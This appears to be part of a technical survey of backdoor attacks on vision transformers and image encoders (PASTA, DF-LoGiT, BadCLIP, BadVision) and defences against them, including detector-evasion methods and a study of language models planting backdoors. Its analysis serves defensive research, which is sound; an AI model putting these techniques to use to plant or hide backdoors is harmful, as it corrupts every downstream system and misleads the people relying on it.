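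The formula assumes that any one surviving copy of the trigger is enough, which is why it helps to train the model to respond to a trigger in any patch. Pasting ten copies of an ordinary BadNets patch around the image would add little if the model responds to only one position. An attacker who only poisons the data may happen to get a trigger that also works in other positions, but PASTA's attacker trains the model to respond that way.

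The attack does somewhat worse on real images than the formula predicts. If removal alone explained why a single trigger's ASR fell to 38.2% under dropping, the defence would have dropped about 62% of the squares. The formula would then give ten copies an ASR of 99.2%, but the measured figure was 92.6%. Evidently, a surviving copy doesn't always work when the rest of the picture is damaged.

The same arithmetic helps AIBA. If a defence dropped 80% of the squares at random, all 24 copies would vanish about 0.5% of the time, although neighbouring copies can disappear together when the squares are larger than the model's patches. This is consistent with the low detection rates that Wang and colleagues measured even with 80% of the squares dropped.

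### Stealth measured with one patch, evasion with ten

The evidence for PASTA's stealth and for its resistance to ViT defences comes from images with different numbers of triggers. In the main tests of visibility and attention, Liu and colleagues put a single trigger in the top-left patch. An appendix repeats the measurements with a single trigger in the centre or the bottom-right corner and finds similar or better stealth. The results of 91% to 100% against patch operations and patch blocking come from images with 10 or 20 triggers, and nobody measured the stealth of those images.

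The gap probably doesn't matter for visibility. Each copy of the trigger is as faint as a single one, and because the squares of pixel changes in separate patches add up, $k$ copies change the picture $\sqrt{k}$ times as much as one. On ImageNet, a single trigger changed the picture by 2.3 on the scale that Liu and colleagues use. Ten copies would change it by about 7 and twenty by about 10, compared with 39 for BadNets.

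No such calculation works for attention. The training compared each clean image with a version that contained a single trigger, so the loss never penalised the combined effect of ten triggers. Together, they might leave the attention maps nearly unchanged or alter them noticeably. The test against blocking doesn't show which, because a defence that covers one region fails against ten triggers whether or not it can detect them.

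Liu and colleagues left AIBA out of their comparison because its trigger is spread over several patches, but so is PASTA's in the configuration that beat the defences. A direct comparison would have been informative, since AIBA's stealth measurements do use all 24 of its triggered patches, as its defence tests do.

The question matters for newer detectors that rely on attention. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) assumes that a trigger takes over the model's attention. If so, masking parts of a triggered image should have little effect until the trigger is masked, whereas masking a clean image should have a gradual effect. AIBA and PASTA are designed to violate that assumption. Huang and colleagues describe AIBA in their review of earlier attacks but did not test their attention-based detector on AIBA or PASTA.

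### Blurring the picture

Liu and colleagues propose a defence against their own attack in an appendix. The user applies a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, before the image enters the model. A faint pattern that relies on fine differences between neighbouring pixels loses much of its detail, while the shape of an object survives. The table shows the ASR after filtering with 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 pixel windows. Before filtering, it was 100% or very close.

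| Triggers in each image | ImageNet subset, 3 by 3 | ImageNet subset, 5 by 5 | CIFAR-10, 3 by 3 | CIFAR-10, 5 by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, same patch every time | 62.30% | 1.17% | 91.21% | 27.53% |
| 10, same patches every time | 100.00% | 4.49% | 100.00% | 82.22% |
| 20, random patches | 99.21% | 5.66% | 100.00% | 67.57% |

The larger window nearly eliminated the backdoor on the ImageNet subset, even with 20 triggers, and changed clean accuracy by an average of 0.32 points. Patch blocking reduced clean accuracy far more and did nothing against ten triggers. On CIFAR-10, the same filter left an ASR of 82% when the ten triggers were in fixed patches. Liu and colleagues suggest that more copies raise the chance of one landing in a detailed part of the image, where it is harder to filter out. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny, and enlarging them about sevenfold for the model makes them smooth,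 so even a blurred trigger may stand out.

This test used different models from the main experiments, at least on the ImageNet subset. Their clean accuracy before filtering was between 80% and 86%, compared with 96% in the main results, so the 5 by 5 filter's success may not carry over exactly to the stronger model.

The attacker in this test also didn't expect the filter. Someone who controls training could include filtered images when teaching the backdoor, as PASTA does with different trigger positions. The trigger might then need to be coarser or stronger, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether it would stay invisible.

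## DF-LoGiT: a backdoor written directly into the weights

The attacker in DF-LoGiT, which Shen and colleagues published in February 2026, is the checkpoint editor described earlier, who edits the weights of a ViT that someone else trained honestly. Unlike PASTA, the attack needs no training images. On one consumer graphics card, the edit took about 3 milliseconds for a backdoor with one trigger and 44 milliseconds for one with three, while PASTA needs about a day on a graphics card for ImageNet.

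### Why the method for CNNs failed

The idea of setting weights by hand predates ViT backdoors. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) changed weights directly and kept the ASR above 96% on four datasets and four network designs. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024) report in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* that this method still needed some clean images to guide the changes, and they removed that requirement for CNNs.

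The DFBA attack picks one neuron in each layer to form a path from the image to the output. The first neuron reacts only to the trigger, the next ones amplify its signal, and the last step raises the target class's score and lowers the others. The attack success rate was 100% on every model tested, and accuracy fell by less than 3%.

When Shen and colleagues adapted DFBA to DeiT-Small, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.83% to 2.12%, and the ASR was 0%. In a CNN, a neuron passes its result to the same neighbourhood in the next layer, so a path of single neurons can carry a signal through the network. In a ViT, attention mixes every patch with all the others before the trigger's signal can build up in the CLS token. The researchers checked this by measuring how well the CLS token separated triggered from clean images after each layer. The AUROC stayed near 0.5, the level of random guessing,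 with DFBA and close to 1 with DF-LoGiT.

The comparison depends on the DF-LoGiT paper's own adaptation of DFBA, though the paper reports that other choices of neuron and signal strength did no better. Clean accuracy also collapsed, which shows that the adaptation damaged the model's normal processing. The experiment shows that copying the CNN method directly fails, but a more careful adaptation might do better.

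### A private route through the network

DF-LoGiT gives the trigger a route of its own, built in four stages.

The first stage makes the model detect the trigger. The attacker chooses an attention head in the first layer and uses the weights alone to compute a 16-by-16-pixel patch that the head responds to strongly. The attacker then amplifies this response so that the CLS token draws heavily on the patch whenever it is present. Because the pattern depends on the model's weights, the attacker can't choose an arbitrary trigger, such as a yellow Post-it note.

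In the second stage, the model uses one number in the CLS token, reserved by the attacker, to record that the trigger is present.

The third stage carries the reserved number to the last layer almost unchanged. Each layer adds its results to the CLS token's existing values, which would normally distort the number within a few layers, so the attacker suppresses what the middle layers add to it.

In the fourth stage, a single neuron in the last layer pushes the CLS token towards the target class if the reserved number is high enough.

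Shen and colleagues disabled the stages one at a time in a version of the attack with three triggers. Without either the stored signal or the final shift, the ASR fell to almost zero. Without the protected route, the attack still worked on 95.61% of images with all three triggers, but clean accuracy fell from 78.23% to 53.28%, and the model put 32% of images with too few triggers in the target class. The protected route therefore mainly keeps the model usable. When the researchers pointed the final shift at a different class, the attack moved there with an ASR of at least 98.65%, so an attacker can change the target without changing the trigger.

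The table gives results on ImageNet for the version with one trigger.

| Model | Accuracy, original → edited | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.13% → 70.93% | 99.85% |
| DeiT-Small | 79.83% → 79.36% | 100.00% |
| ViT-Base | 80.99% → 79.67% | 100.00% |

PASTA lowered a ViT-Base's accuracy by 3.96 points on the same dataset, more than DF-LoGiT did. But DF-LoGiT's triggers are visible patches, and Shen and colleagues didn't try to make them faint.

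### Two triggers out of three

The version that Shen and colleagues tested against defences has three different trigger patches in three places, each with its own attention head. A neuron in the first layer combines the three responses and switches the backdoor on only if at least two triggers are present. On average, the model gave the target label to only 0.26% of images with a single trigger, so someone who found and tested one patch would conclude that it was harmless.

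The ASR was 95.10%, 99.79% and 100% for the three possible pairs of triggers, and 100% for all three triggers together. Clean accuracy was 78.88%, about one percentage point below the original model's.

The rule also has a cost for the attacker, which a simple count makes clear. If the attacker stamps $n$ triggers on an image, the backdoor needs $m$ of them, and the defence hides $k$, the attack survives when

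$$n - k \ge m .$$

An attacker who expects the defence to hide $k$ triggers must therefore stamp at least $m + k$. The table applies this to DF-LoGiT and, for comparison, to PASTA, assuming that any one of PASTA's copies is enough.

| Attack | Stamped ($n$) | Needed ($m$) | Most that the defence can hide without stopping the attack ($n-m$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-LoGiT, one trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 |
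| DF-LoGiT, two of three triggers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DF-LoGiT, all three triggers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PASTA, ten copies | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Requiring several parts makes a backdoor harder to find by accident but easier to break, because the attacker has fewer triggers to spare.

The same count predicts the effect of a defence that drops squares of the image at random. If each trigger survives with probability $p$, both triggers of a pair survive with probability $p^2$, and at least two of three survive with probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$. Shen and colleagues dropped different shares of DeiT-Small's input and measured the ASR.

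| Share of squares dropped | Two triggers, predicted | Two triggers, measured | Three triggers, predicted | Three triggers, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.0% | 81.08% | 97.2% | 97.60% |
| 30% | 49.0% | 49.10% | 78.4% | 79.03% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 24.62% | 50.0% | 50.11% |

DF-LoGiT's results closely match the prediction. PASTA did worse than its formula predicted because a surviving copy didn't always work in a damaged picture, but DF-LoGiT's stored signal seems unaffected by damage to the rest of the image. If any one of the three triggers were enough, 87.5% of attacks would survive the loss of half the squares, compared with 50% under the two-of-three rule.

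### Results against four defences

The main tests used the two-of-three version on DeiT-Small with ImageNet. Three of the four defences give the following results.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR, two triggers | ASR, three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.88% | 98.30% | 100.00% |
| Fine-pruning | 79.55% | 92.51% | 100.00% |
| Patch processing | 76.07% | 93.14% | 100.00% |
| Patch blocking | 78.58% | 14.38% | 98.82% |

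Patch blocking worked well against two triggers, reducing the attack success rate to 14.38%. Its black square missed both triggers in 12% to 15% of images, which matches that rate. In the other images, it hid one of the two triggers the backdoor needs. With three triggers, the backdoor still works when one is hidden. The square also missed all three triggers in 40.46% of the three-trigger images.

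These results show that interpretation maps can reveal DF-LoGiT's triggers, since the map led to a trigger in about 85% of the images with two triggers. A defender could also cover two regions, which could leave only one of three triggers when the backdoor needs two, but Shen and colleagues didn't test this. It would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, since covering the four patches with the highest attention lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points in the AIBA tests. The attacker could respond by adding a fourth trigger and keeping the two-trigger threshold, but this would put a fourth visible patch on the image.

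Patch processing flagged 6.15% of images with two triggers and none with three, but 9.04% of clean images. Shen and colleagues ran only the half of the defence that drops squares, because its designers recommend that half for patch triggers. The shuffling half, which flags unusual stability, was also worth trying, because images with three triggers reliably kept their label when squares were dropped.

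### Fine-pruning and the neurons that look busy

The other two defences try to clean or inspect the model before anyone uses it. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that backdoors tend to occupy neurons that stay dormant on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes neurons starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy has fallen by about four points. A short round of retraining on clean images then recovers the lost accuracy.

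Pruning and retraining are both necessary. Retraining alone barely changes a dormant neuron, because training updates only the neurons that clean images activate. In a speech recogniser, retraining alone lowered the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5%, while pruning and retraining together lowered it to 2%. In a traffic-sign detector, the rate was still 28.8% after both steps.

DF-LoGiT's attacker isn't stronger than the one the defence was meant for, because the 2018 threat model already included an attacker who controls training completely and may set weights by hand. The attacks differ in whether the backdoor's neurons look dormant.

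Shen and colleagues pruned neurons in all 12 layers of DeiT-Small until accuracy fell past the limit. This removed 644 neurons (3.49%) but not the two that control the backdoor, one in the first layer and one in the last. Ranked from least to most active among the 1,536 neurons in each layer, these two came 1,535th and 1,523rd. Further pruning without retraining reduced clean accuracy to 57.26% and left the attack intact. The researchers conclude that the two neurons are highly active on clean images, so a defence that looks for dormant neurons can't find them.

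That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the design, in which both neurons stay shut unless enough triggers are present. The measurement probably explains this. Shen and colleagues recorded each neuron's value before the activation function, which turns strongly negative values into almost zero, and ignored the sign. A shut neuron has a large negative value at that point, so it ranks as very active even though it passes on almost nothing. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg instead defined dormancy by the output after the activation function.

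By the original definition, both neurons would probably rank among the most dormant in the model, so pruning would remove them early. That would defeat the attack, since the ASR was at most 0.01% when the researchers disabled the first-layer neuron. The 92.51% in the table is therefore weak evidence that fine-pruning fails against DF-LoGiT.

An attacker who expected the stricter measurement could adapt. The 2018 paper describes an attack that makes clean and triggered images activate the same neurons and leaves decoy neurons for the defender to prune. Pruning alone failed against this attack, but pruning with retraining still worked. The paper doesn't guarantee that this defense would work against an attacker who chooses the weights so that retraining on clean data never removes the backdoor.

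### Neural Cleanse and the missing slope

Neural Cleanse, introduced by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and asks whether one of them is suspiciously small. With $M$ for a mask that sets how far each pixel is replaced and $\Delta$ for the replacement colours, the search for class $y$ solves

$$\min_{M,\Delta} \; \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-M)\,x + M\Delta),\, y\big) + \lambda \lvert M \rvert .$$

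The first term rewards changes that send every clean image $x$ to class $y$, and the second penalises large changes, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. An honest model should need a large change for every class. A backdoored one should need only something about the size of the trigger for the target class. If $s_y$ is the size of the mask found for class $y$, the suspicion score is

$$\frac{\lvert s_y - \mathrm{median}(s) \rvert}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}},$$

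where MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their own median. A score above 2 on an unusually small mask marks the class as infected. In the original tests, all six backdoored CNNs scored above 3 and their clean counterparts below 2.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested nine triggers for one class, using white squares in different places, and each square worked alone. They repeated the search until it had removed all nine. They didn't test a trigger that needs several parts together.

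On DF-LoGiT, the standard search found masks that worked on nearly every image for every class scanned, but they covered more than half of the picture, which is too large to reveal anything about the backdoor. Shen and colleagues then limited the mask to 2% of the pixels, slightly more than the 1.5% that the three real triggers cover. This time the search singled out "pencil sharpener" with a score of 3.05, but the real target was "goldfish". The reconstructed trigger for pencil sharpener worked on 0.03% of images, and the one for goldfish worked on none.

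The two-of-three rule may explain this. The search improves its candidate in small steps, following pixel changes that raise the class score. With a single trigger, even a rough approximation may raise the score slightly, which gives the search a direction. Under the two-of-three rule, a good copy of one trigger doesn't raise the score until a second is also nearly right, so the search has no gradient to follow.

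The rule may not be the whole reason, because Neural Cleanse has problems even without one. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that Neural Cleanse's search can produce near-perfect triggers for classes the attacker never touched, and that it can get stuck before it finds a real one. Neural Cleanse also missed PASTA and named the wrong class for BadViT. Shen and colleagues didn't run it on their single-trigger version, a test that would have shown how much the rule contributes.

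A score of 3.05 is an alarm even if it points to the wrong class, and a cautious user might reject the model because of it. Judging that alarm would require the score of the unedited DeiT-Small under the same limit, which the paper doesn't give. To save time, the researchers scanned only 100 of the 1,000 classes, though they made sure to include goldfish.

### What the tests leave open

All four defence tests used the same model, and only one involved retraining, a single light pass over about 15 images per class. Yet Shen and colleagues motivate their attack with users who adapt downloaded checkpoints to their own tasks. That normally means replacing the classification head, and DF-LoGiT aims its final shift at a class in the original head. The edited layers might still push the CLS token in the same direction, but the class this favours would depend on the new head, so the attacker couldn't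 know it in advance.

The tests also omit newer repair methods. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), for instance, combines selective pruning with retraining on as little as 0.1% of the clean data, and its experiments include ViTs.

Shen and colleagues also looked for statistical traces in the weights and found none, but their figures cover only the edits that protect the signal as it passes through the middle layers. They show one layer and say the others look the same. They don't report the same check for the larger edits that amplify the trigger and switch on the backdoor.

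### Checking where a checkpoint came from

Editing a checkpoint may soon require little expertise. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five general-purpose language models a network's weights and a written description of the backdoor to plant, but no task data and no way to run the network. All five planted a backdoor in a small digit classifier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded with a ResNet-18 and a small language model, reaching an ASR of 100% on all three targets, none of which was a ViT.

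Against this kind of attacker, comparing cryptographic hashes takes little effort and can work better than any of the four defences. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight changes the code. If the honest developer publishes the hash of the original DeiT-Small, anyone can compare it with the hash of a downloaded copy. A DF-LoGiT edit would fail the comparison even if pruning or trigger searches missed it. Shen and colleagues recommend stronger controls to verify where checkpoints come from and whether anyone has altered them.

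A digital signature also ties the hash to the publisher's secret key. *Sentry* (2025) proposes checking such signatures every time a model loads, to catch tampering at the model hub, in transit or on the user's disk.

These checks work only if the user knows which publisher to expect. The attacker in *Neural Cleanse* may post a supposedly improved version of someone else's model online. That file should differ from the original, so a failed hash comparison doesn't show that it has a backdoor, and the attacker can sign it with a valid key. Users can refuse modified copies from strangers, but they would also have to give up the many honest ones.

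The checks don't help if the original trainer is the attacker. The first published file already contains the backdoor, its hash matches, its signature is genuine, and there is no earlier clean file to compare it with. Sentry's threat model assumes that the provider who signs the model is secure, which is false in this case. The trainer could also use DF-LoGiT's edits before release, so a user couldn't tell from a valid signature whether the weights came from ordinary training. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) makes the general point for language models that signatures and records of a model's ancestry can authenticate its source but don't establish how it behaves.

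*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests that developers publish hashes of their training datasets in a log that nobody can rewrite, before training starts. This would stop a developer from later changing its claim about which data it used, and it could help to trace poisoned data supplied by an outsider. A dishonest developer could still log a clean dataset and train on a different one, or edit the weights after training. To rule that out, someone else would have to repeat the training or supervise it.

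In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a theoretical paper from 2026, the secret input that activates a trainer's backdoor also serves as proof of who trained the model.

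## BadVision and other backdoored image encoders

A user who replaces a DF-LoGiT model's classification head may also remove the attacker's target class. The attacks in this section change only the encoder. The attacker chooses where triggered images should lie in the embedding space, and that choice affects every system later built on the encoder.

### Why one encoder reaches many systems

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder without class labels. CLIP, the best-known example, pairs an image encoder $f$ with a text encoder $g$, and OpenAI trained both on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Training pulls each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify an image $x$ without further training. The user writes a sentence $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model predicts

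$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_c)\big),$$

where cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. This is called zero-shot classification.

Developers also train small classifiers on the image embeddings, or connect the image encoder to a language model. LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures in free text, uses CLIP's ViT, and MiniGPT-4 uses another ViT, EVA. Both keep the encoder frozen while training the rest of the system, so a backdoor in the encoder stays unchanged in the finished system. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) describes such encoders as shared components whose weaknesses spread to every system built on them, including robots.

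### BadEncoder and DRUPE

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) introduced the first attack of this kind. The attacker is either the company that trains the encoder or a third party that republishes a tampered copy. In either case, the attacker controls the encoder's training but cannot see the user's data or interfere when the user trains a classifier.

Suppose the attacker wants a future traffic-sign classifier to label triggered images as stop signs. The attacker downloads a few pictures of stop signs and fine-tunes the encoder until any image with the trigger gets an embedding close to theirs. Other loss terms keep the embeddings of clean images and of the downloaded stop signs close to those from the original encoder. When the user then trains a classifier normally on the encoder's embeddings, it learns to label embeddings like these as stop signs, and so it labels triggered images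 as stop signs too. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for German traffic signs, the ASR was 99%.

The weakness is that triggered images all get nearly the same embedding. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang et al., 2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between triggered images in one BadEncoder model, against 0.27 between clean images. DECREE, a scanner for encoders, uses this weakness by searching for the smallest image change that makes the embeddings of many different pictures alike. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. On a BadEncoder model, the change it found was about a twelfth of the size needed on a clean encoder.

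Tao and colleagues' own attack, DRUPE, assumes the same control over training and hides the triggered embeddings among clean ones. One loss term reduces the distance between the two groups relative to the spread of the clean embeddings, because minimising the distance alone would also squeeze the clean embeddings together. Other terms scatter the triggered embeddings across the target class. To do this, the attacker makes 50 cropped and recoloured variants of each downloaded picture, pulls each triggered embedding towards that of the nearest variant, and pushes the triggered embeddings away from one another.

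The first five rows of the table are averages over nine dataset combinations. The last two come from encoders trained on CIFAR-10. Beatrix is a detector that looks for abnormal features in individual images, and guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Measure | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 81.31% | 80.52% |
| ASR | 99.01% | 97.65% |
| Similarity between triggered images | 0.96 | 0.39 |
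| Similarity between clean images | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Distance between triggered and clean embeddings | 12.27 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy of Beatrix | 96.95% | 51.65% |
| Backdoored encoders that DECREE caught | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Tao and colleagues also consider a defender who knows that the attack used three reference pictures. They argue that DECREE would need about 15 images whose triggered versions all lie near the same reference picture. The chance of drawing such a set at random is about $(1/3)^{14}$, or two in ten million. This probably understates the defender's chances, because in their own experiment DECREE caught nine out of ten encoders when only 80% of its images came from one group. If 12 images out of 15 are enough, the chance rises to about one in 1,200. A defender can draw again, but would still have to scan each encoder a great many times.

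Most of these experiments used CNNs. Huang and colleagues later ran DRUPE on a small ViT, where two other detectors that examine embeddings flagged more than 95% of the triggered images, but they also flagged more than a fifth of the clean ones.

### BadCLIP: a trigger that resembles the target from the start

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, assume an attacker who controls training, but their method doesn't need that much power. It uses CLIP's ordinary loss and changes only 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs, so an attacker could also publish the poisoned dataset and wait for someone to train on it. (A different attack with the same name, by Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024), works through prompt learning.)

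Before any poisoning, BadCLIP optimises its trigger, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, on the clean CLIP model so that the embeddings of images carrying it move towards captions about bananas and real photographs of bananas, and away from other pictures. The attacker then pairs the triggered images with genuine banana captions. Because the trigger already moves images towards the banana target, training changes the weights very little, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. The detector DECREE looks for a small image change that acts as a trigger, and its score is the size of that change as a share of the largest possible change. A score below 0.1 marks an encoder as backdoored. BadCLIP scored 0.136 and the clean encoder 0.167, while four older attacks scored 0.054 or less.

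In zero-shot classification on ImageNet, the attack had an ASR of 98.81%, and clean accuracy fell from 59.69% to 58.60%. Huang and colleagues reproduced the attack on a CLIP model with a ViT encoder and got an ASR of 99.99%.

Liang and colleagues also trained a new classifier on the frozen embeddings of 50,000 clean images. BadCLIP's ASR was 99.14%. None of the five older attacks in that test exceeded 0.18%, although most had worked well in zero-shot classification. The older attacks probably failed because they tie the trigger to the caption, and the new classifier uses no captions. It learns to recognise bananas only from the embeddings of banana photographs, and BadCLIP had optimised its trigger to match those too.

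Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, found that invisible triggers designed for supervised learning are less effective for poisoning self-supervised learning, because they resemble the random alterations it applies to training images. They therefore optimised a trigger to differ from those alterations.

### BadVision: one picture in place of another

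To fool a classifier, a triggered image only has to resemble the target class in general, such as bananas. A vision-language model uses much more detail, sometimes over 40,000 numbers per image, and describes colours, backgrounds and actions. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested whether BadCLIP could make triggered images resemble one particular picture. The average similarity to that picture rose only from 0.120 to 0.127 on one CLIP ViT and from 0.232 to 0.244 on another. They say this is because CLIP's training compares images and captions in a small shared space that loses detail, and because a poisoner can't predict the exact embeddings that someone else's training will produce.

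BadVision requires the attacker to control the encoder's training. The attacker starts with a clean encoder and 5,000 ordinary photographs, and doesn't need to know which vision-language model will use the encoder or for what task. The attacker picks a target picture, such as the Mona Lisa, and tries to make the encoder give every triggered image nearly the same embedding as that picture. The trigger is a single noise pattern that covers the whole image and changes no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

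In the first stage, the attacker freezes the encoder and optimises the noise to bring triggered embeddings closer to the target. Noise of this strength isn't enough by itself, as a similar pattern applied to a clean encoder had an ASR of 10% to 53% on LLaVA, depending on the dataset. In the second stage, the attacker fixes the trigger and fine-tunes the encoder with three loss terms.

| Term | What it rewards | What the attacker gains |
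|---|---|---|
| Attack | Triggered images get the target picture's embedding | The vision-language model describes the target picture |
| Normal function | Clean images keep the embeddings of the original encoder | Systems built on the encoder work as expected |
| Trigger focus | Images with any other noise pattern also keep their original embeddings | DECREE finds no small change that gathers the embeddings |

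The third term addresses a side effect of the first. Teaching an encoder to react to one pattern makes it oversensitive to others, and DECREE can find one of these patterns without knowing the real trigger. DRUPE avoids detection by scattering the embeddings of its triggered images, but BadVision can't, because any distance from the target picture's embedding loses detail. The attacker instead runs a search much like DECREE's during training. Each time the search finds a noise pattern that gathers the embeddings, the attacker trains the encoder to respond to that pattern as a clean encoder would. CLIP's DECREE score was 0.220 with this term and 0.051 without it, against 0.223 for the clean encoder.

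Liu and Zhang count an attack as successful if the caption contains the main subject of the target picture. BadVision's attack success rate was 100% on LLaVA for all five datasets and 98% to 99% on MiniGPT-4. BadEncoder reached 99% to 100% on MiniGPT-4, but DECREE detected it. On LLaVA, BadEncoder reached at most 4% and ruined the model's performance on clean images.

The next table shows how well the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA performed. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions. In the last benchmark, the model must say whether particular objects are in the picture.

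| Benchmark | Clean encoder | BadVision, clean images | BadVision, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, caption score | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| VQAv2, question accuracy | 78.5% | 78.4% | 35.1% |
| GQA, question accuracy | 62.3% | 61.7% | 34.4% |
| POPE (adversarial version), F1 score | 83.7 | 83.6 | 1.2 |

LLaVA's accuracy of about 35% on triggered images is weak evidence that it still gets information from the real picture. More than a third of the questions have only two possible answers, and LLaVA got 54% of those right, which is close to chance. On open-ended questions, its accuracy was 14.73%. On clean images, the backdoor mainly hurt captioning, where scores fell by 3.9 to 4.7 points on three datasets.

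The language model is unmodified, so its answers are fluent and consistent with each other. In one example, the picture shows vehicles waiting at a red light, and the user asks whether the driver can keep going at the same speed. LLaVA answered that the driver must slow down when the image was clean, but with the trigger it answered yes and described a clear, tree-lined road. Earlier attacks on complete vision-language models mostly inserted a fixed sentence into the answer, which a user would notice more easily.

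The same backdoored encoder also reached an ASR of 100% in the 13-billion-weight LLaVA with no further training. ImgTroj, which alters the parts of the model outside the encoder, reached 86.3% on the smaller version. It had to be repeated for the larger one, where it reached 65.7%.

It is less certain that the trigger works outside a laboratory. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that images often change as they spread online and that these changes may destroy the noise pattern, a problem they leave open.

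### When the output has no label

Patch processing, STRIP and Scale-Up all depend on how the predicted class responds when the image is altered, but LLaVA generates text instead of predicting a class. If a defender removes a few patches from a photograph of a cat, the caption might change from "a cat on a rug" to "a cat lying on a carpet". Both captions are correct, so counting changed captions would flag a harmless image. Huang and colleagues therefore left patch processing, Scale-Up and a third label-based detector out of their BadVision tests.

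Searches for the trigger have a similar problem. Neural Cleanse tries every class in turn, but BadVision's target can be any image, so there is no list of targets to try. Neural Cleanse also failed to find the backdoor in classifiers built on encoders backdoored with BadEncoder, even though those classifiers do have classes to try.

A defender could partly restore a label by asking the model a yes-or-no question, or by using another model to judge whether two captions mean the same thing. The question must ask about something the trigger changes, and the caption comparison needs a threshold for how much captions may vary. Both methods require the language model to generate a new answer for every perturbed copy of the image, which takes a lot of compute. None of these papers tests either method.

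Detectors that examine the encoder's embeddings or attention don't need a label. One of them, by Huang and colleagues, flagged 96% of BadVision's triggered images.

### Whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor

A frozen encoder keeps its backdoor, so the user's best chance of removing it is to retrain the encoder on clean data. The table shows the results of researchers' attempts to do this.

| Attack | What the user does | ASR before | ASR after |
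|---|---|---|---|
| DRUPE | Trains the encoder together with a new classifier | 96.72% | 48.55% |
| BadCLIP | Repeats CLIP's ordinary training on 100,000 clean pairs | 98.81% | 92.50% |
| BadCLIP | Applies CleanCLIP with the same number of clean pairs | 98.81% | 89.60% |
| BadCLIP | Applies CleanCLIP with pairs from another collection | 98.81% | 87.21% |
| BadCLIP | Applies CleanCLIP, then trains a new classifier | 99.14% | 66.40% |
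| BadVision | Fine-tunes on 30,000 clean images for three passes | 100% | 94.17% |

*CleanCLIP* (2023) introduced a fine-tuning defence that adds a loss computed on altered copies of images and captions. The defence reduced the ASR of a BadNets-style patch from 96.34% to 17.13%, so it works on simpler attacks, but *CleanerCLIP* (2024) confirms that such defences fail against BadCLIP.

Liang and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the clean examples conflict with it. Ordinary banana photographs with banana captions don't conflict with BadCLIP, because its triggered images already lie close to them. Optimising the trigger towards both captions and photographs helped it survive. After CleanCLIP, the ASR was 87.56% for this trigger, compared with 74.47% for one optimised only towards captions and 65.24% for one optimised only towards photographs.

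Fine-tuning for longer might do more, but it can also lower accuracy. Even on a CLIP model with no backdoor, CleanCLIP lowered zero-shot accuracy from 59.69% to 55.44%. With the other collection of pairs, the accuracy of the backdoored models fell to about 50%.

DRUPE lost about half of its ASR, the largest drop in the table, when the user retrained the whole network for the new task. Tao and colleagues compare this to training a new model from scratch and argue that few users have the resources to do it with a large encoder. Their network was a small CNN, so the result doesn't show how much retraining a large ViT would need. BadVision was tested on a large ViT, but with only one fairly light round of fine-tuning, so a more determined user might still be able to remove the backdoor despite the 94.17% result.

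A newer attack, *BadCLIP++* (2026), is designed to make its backdoor persist. It limits how far the weights move during poisoning and keeps triggered embeddings tightly grouped near the centre of the target class. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, it reached near-perfect ASR in tests covering five architectures and nineteen defences. The paper also proves that clean fine-tuning and backdoor training can push the weights in similar directions, in which case further clean training does little to undo the backdoor.

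## DetectViT: comparing attention heads at test time

DetectViT, a detector by Huang and colleagues, covers both BadVision and TrojViT with one test. A detector that counts label changes can't check BadVision's triggered images, and one that examines embeddings misses most of TrojViT's. DetectViT uses only the attention weights that a ViT already computes when it processes an image. The user needs access to those weights and a small set of clean images, but no training data or knowledge of the trigger. Someone who has downloaded a checkpoint can therefore run it, but SWARM's cloud customer can't, because the provider returns only labels.

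### What a trigger does to the heads

On a clean image, the heads in a layer attend to different regions but spread their attention about equally widely. Huang and colleagues found that triggers disrupt this in two ways. A conspicuous patch trigger pulls nearly every head onto the same spot, which they call complete hijacking. A faint trigger covering the whole image causes partial hijacking, in which some heads spread their attention over almost all image patches and others narrow it to the few where the trigger is strongest.

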